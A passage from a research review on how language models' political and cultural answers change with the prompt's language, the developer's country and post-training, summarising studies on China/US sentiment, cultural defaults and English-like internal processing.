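| GPT-4o mini | 33.4% | 17.9% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 39.7% | 32.6% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.1% | 14.8% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 27.1% | 10.8% | 19.0% | 30.4% |

All four models were less negative about China in Chinese, which fits the *Nature* study. But only the Chinese models became more negative about the United States. If Chinese text alone determined the answers, the American models should have become more negative too. Their developers may have used different text, or later training may have prevented the change.

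Lim and Röttger also measured how much the distribution of answers changed when they switched the language or the country of origin. The average change was 0.066 for language and 0.056 for origin, where 0 means no change. Language mattered more on many Chinese issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, and origin mattered more on most American ones. Testing only in English would show the effect of origin but miss the slightly larger effect of language.

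Broader measures of values may not show an effect of language. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored American and Chinese models on Hofstede's scales. The models reflected the values of the countries where they were developed, but changing the prompt language generally made no statistically significant difference. A model could answer questions about Taiwan differently in another language and still score the same on collectivism.

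### Later training

Later training uses much less material about culture than pretraining does. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets. They found cultural content in 65% of a sample of pretraining text, 12% of a large set of example requests and under 1% of a mostly mathematical set for teaching reasoning. Including more languages increased the number of places covered, but the share of cultural content soon stopped growing.

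If smaller languages have more cultural content, the 65% figure overstates how much of typical pretraining text is cultural, because only about an eighth of the sample was in English. The low shares of cultural content in later training data also don't show that this training removes cultural knowledge, since training on a mathematics problem may not change what a model has learned about weddings. To find out whether it does, researchers need to compare models before and after later training.

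Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used their questions about culture to compare eight pairs of base models and assistants. Most of the assistants named more countries than their base models but concentrated more of their answers on the United States and Japan. The Llama 3.1 8B base model named 109 countries and its assistant named 174, but the evenness of the answers fell from 0.78 to 0.66 (1 means every country is named equally often). Evenness fell in seven of the eight pairs.

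The developers of the OLMo models publish versions from intermediate stages of training, which makes it possible to trace when the change happened. Most of the fall in evenness came when the developers trained the models on example answers. For OLMo 2 7B, evenness dropped from 0.84 to 0.63 at that stage, then barely changed. But the base models completed a sentence while the assistants answered a question, and this difference in format may explain part of the drop. The comparison was also only in English, so it can't show when models learn to answer Amharic questions with Ethiopian examples.

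In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with their further-trained versions in English, French and Chinese. They gave the models invented disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. In six of the seven pairs, later training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region, though with so few pairs this could be chance (p = 0.125). Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from near neutrality to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1.

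This seems to contradict the *Nature* study, but Bladon and Bent's results for language fit it better. All seven base models were slightly more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Five still were after later training, and the average effect of switching language wasn't significantly larger than before. Later training may therefore create much of a model's general lean, while pretraining text creates at least some of the difference between languages. The evidence is modest, because the shifts in the base models were small and Mistral's base model hardly ever gave either of the two permitted answers.

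### English inside the model

Even when a model reads and writes Japanese, its internal processing may resemble English. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarises several studies that reached this conclusion. If they are right, American assumptions could carry over into every language, and English results would be a better guide to how models answer in other languages.

A model processes text in layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers. Researchers have to infer which language the numbers in the middle layers resemble. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, show that the result depends on the method. One method converts the numbers into words as if they came from the final layer, and the words are often English. Another compares the numbers with those each language typically produces, and it detects much less English in the same layers. Models with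 better multilingual abilities also showed weaker signs of English, which were strong in Llama 2, weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus.

Language models share some processing between languages, though it is too simple to say that they work in English. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) altered models' internal processing of grammar in one language and tested the effect on others. In four models and fifteen languages, it found shared mechanisms rather than separate ones for each language. Values are very different from grammar, so this finding may not apply to them.

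Shared processing should make answers more alike across languages, so it can't by itself explain why they differ. But it may explain why some answers in other languages still fit the United States. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are. It correctly answered green when the question mentioned Japan. The model could give the local answer, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to produce it.

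In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) examined how three open models use knowledge of local customs. They wrote 9,261 scenarios based on descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present. In Indonesia, the host should set it aside to open later. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

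The researchers also compared the models' internal states with and without a country in the prompt. Naming the United States changed those states less than naming any other country, so the models were already behaving much as if the user were American. But all the prompts were in English, which may itself suggest an American user, and the experiment can't show whether the same default would appear in Hindi.

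A second experiment tested whether models lose information about a country when a prompt contradicts it. The prompt named Indonesia but falsely stated that people there open gifts immediately. Such statements cut the share of advice that fitted the real custom from 58–75% to 16–43%. Arif and colleagues then blocked two of the models, Llama and Gemma, from using the false statement while generating their answers. In scenarios where the model had given the right advice when told only the country, blocking raised the success rate from 25.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 17.6% to 85.7% for Gemma.

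The information was still in the models, but their answers did not reflect it. Poor advice for Indonesians therefore does not prove that a model lacks Indonesian training text, and adding more may not help.

### Adaptation or uneven training

Claude's answers differ between languages, which may be because it adapts to the speakers of each language or because its training was uneven. These explanations overlap, since a model learns to adapt from its training. It is more useful to ask whether the answers change in ways that suit the people who speak the language, and whether they change again when Claude learns more about the user.

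There is some evidence that AI assistants adapt their answers to the culture associated with the language of a request. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that the language of everyday questions affects the cultural context of the answers. Someone who asks in Basque about dances probably wants to hear about Basque dances. But an assistant can choose a local example without ranking family duty or frankness as local people would.

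In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write supportive, opposing and neutral texts on 14 political topics in 16 languages. They measured where each model's neutral texts fell between its supportive and opposing ones. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. But the differences between languages matched differences in World Values Survey answers no better than chance would predict, so the models don't seem to be adapting to the values of each language's speakers.

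The models also shared much of the same pattern, although their nine developers are based in five countries. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. Training on similar web text could cause this, but so could the translations, which were the same for every model. Replacing one word with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163, while changing the language moved it by 0.284. Wording could therefore account for part of the effect, though probably not all.

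Jeripity Venkata found that switching to the local language moved Claude and Gemini in opposite directions. The effects were small, but this would be odd if both models were adapting to the same people. Farid and colleagues searched OLMo's training text, but such a search can't settle why the language of a request matters, because a matching page may not have influenced the answer.

Even a close match with local opinion would be weak evidence of adaptation. Suppose people in a country with a controlled press praise their government in surveys, and a model's answers in their language are also favorable. The press may have influenced both sets of answers. The model's answers would match the average citizen's views, but a dissident writing in that language would get the same praise of the government.

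A better test would separate the effect of the language from that of the user. Researchers could give a model the same Chinese request from someone in Beijing, someone in Taipei and someone who has lived in Toronto since childhood. If the model were adapting to users, its answers should vary with what people in each place want. If it gave all three the same answer and changed it only when the request was in English, that would suggest the difference came from the training text. They would need at least two independent translations of the request.

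Researchers could test why a model's advice differs between Hindi and English by training matched models, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, and giving them everyday tasks. One model might get twice as much Hindi text with the same mix of views, and another the same amount with a different mix. If extra text alone made the Hindi advice more like the English advice, a shortage of Hindi text would be a likely cause of the difference. If only the new mix changed the advice, the cause would be what the text says, and tests in English would be unlikely to reveal it.
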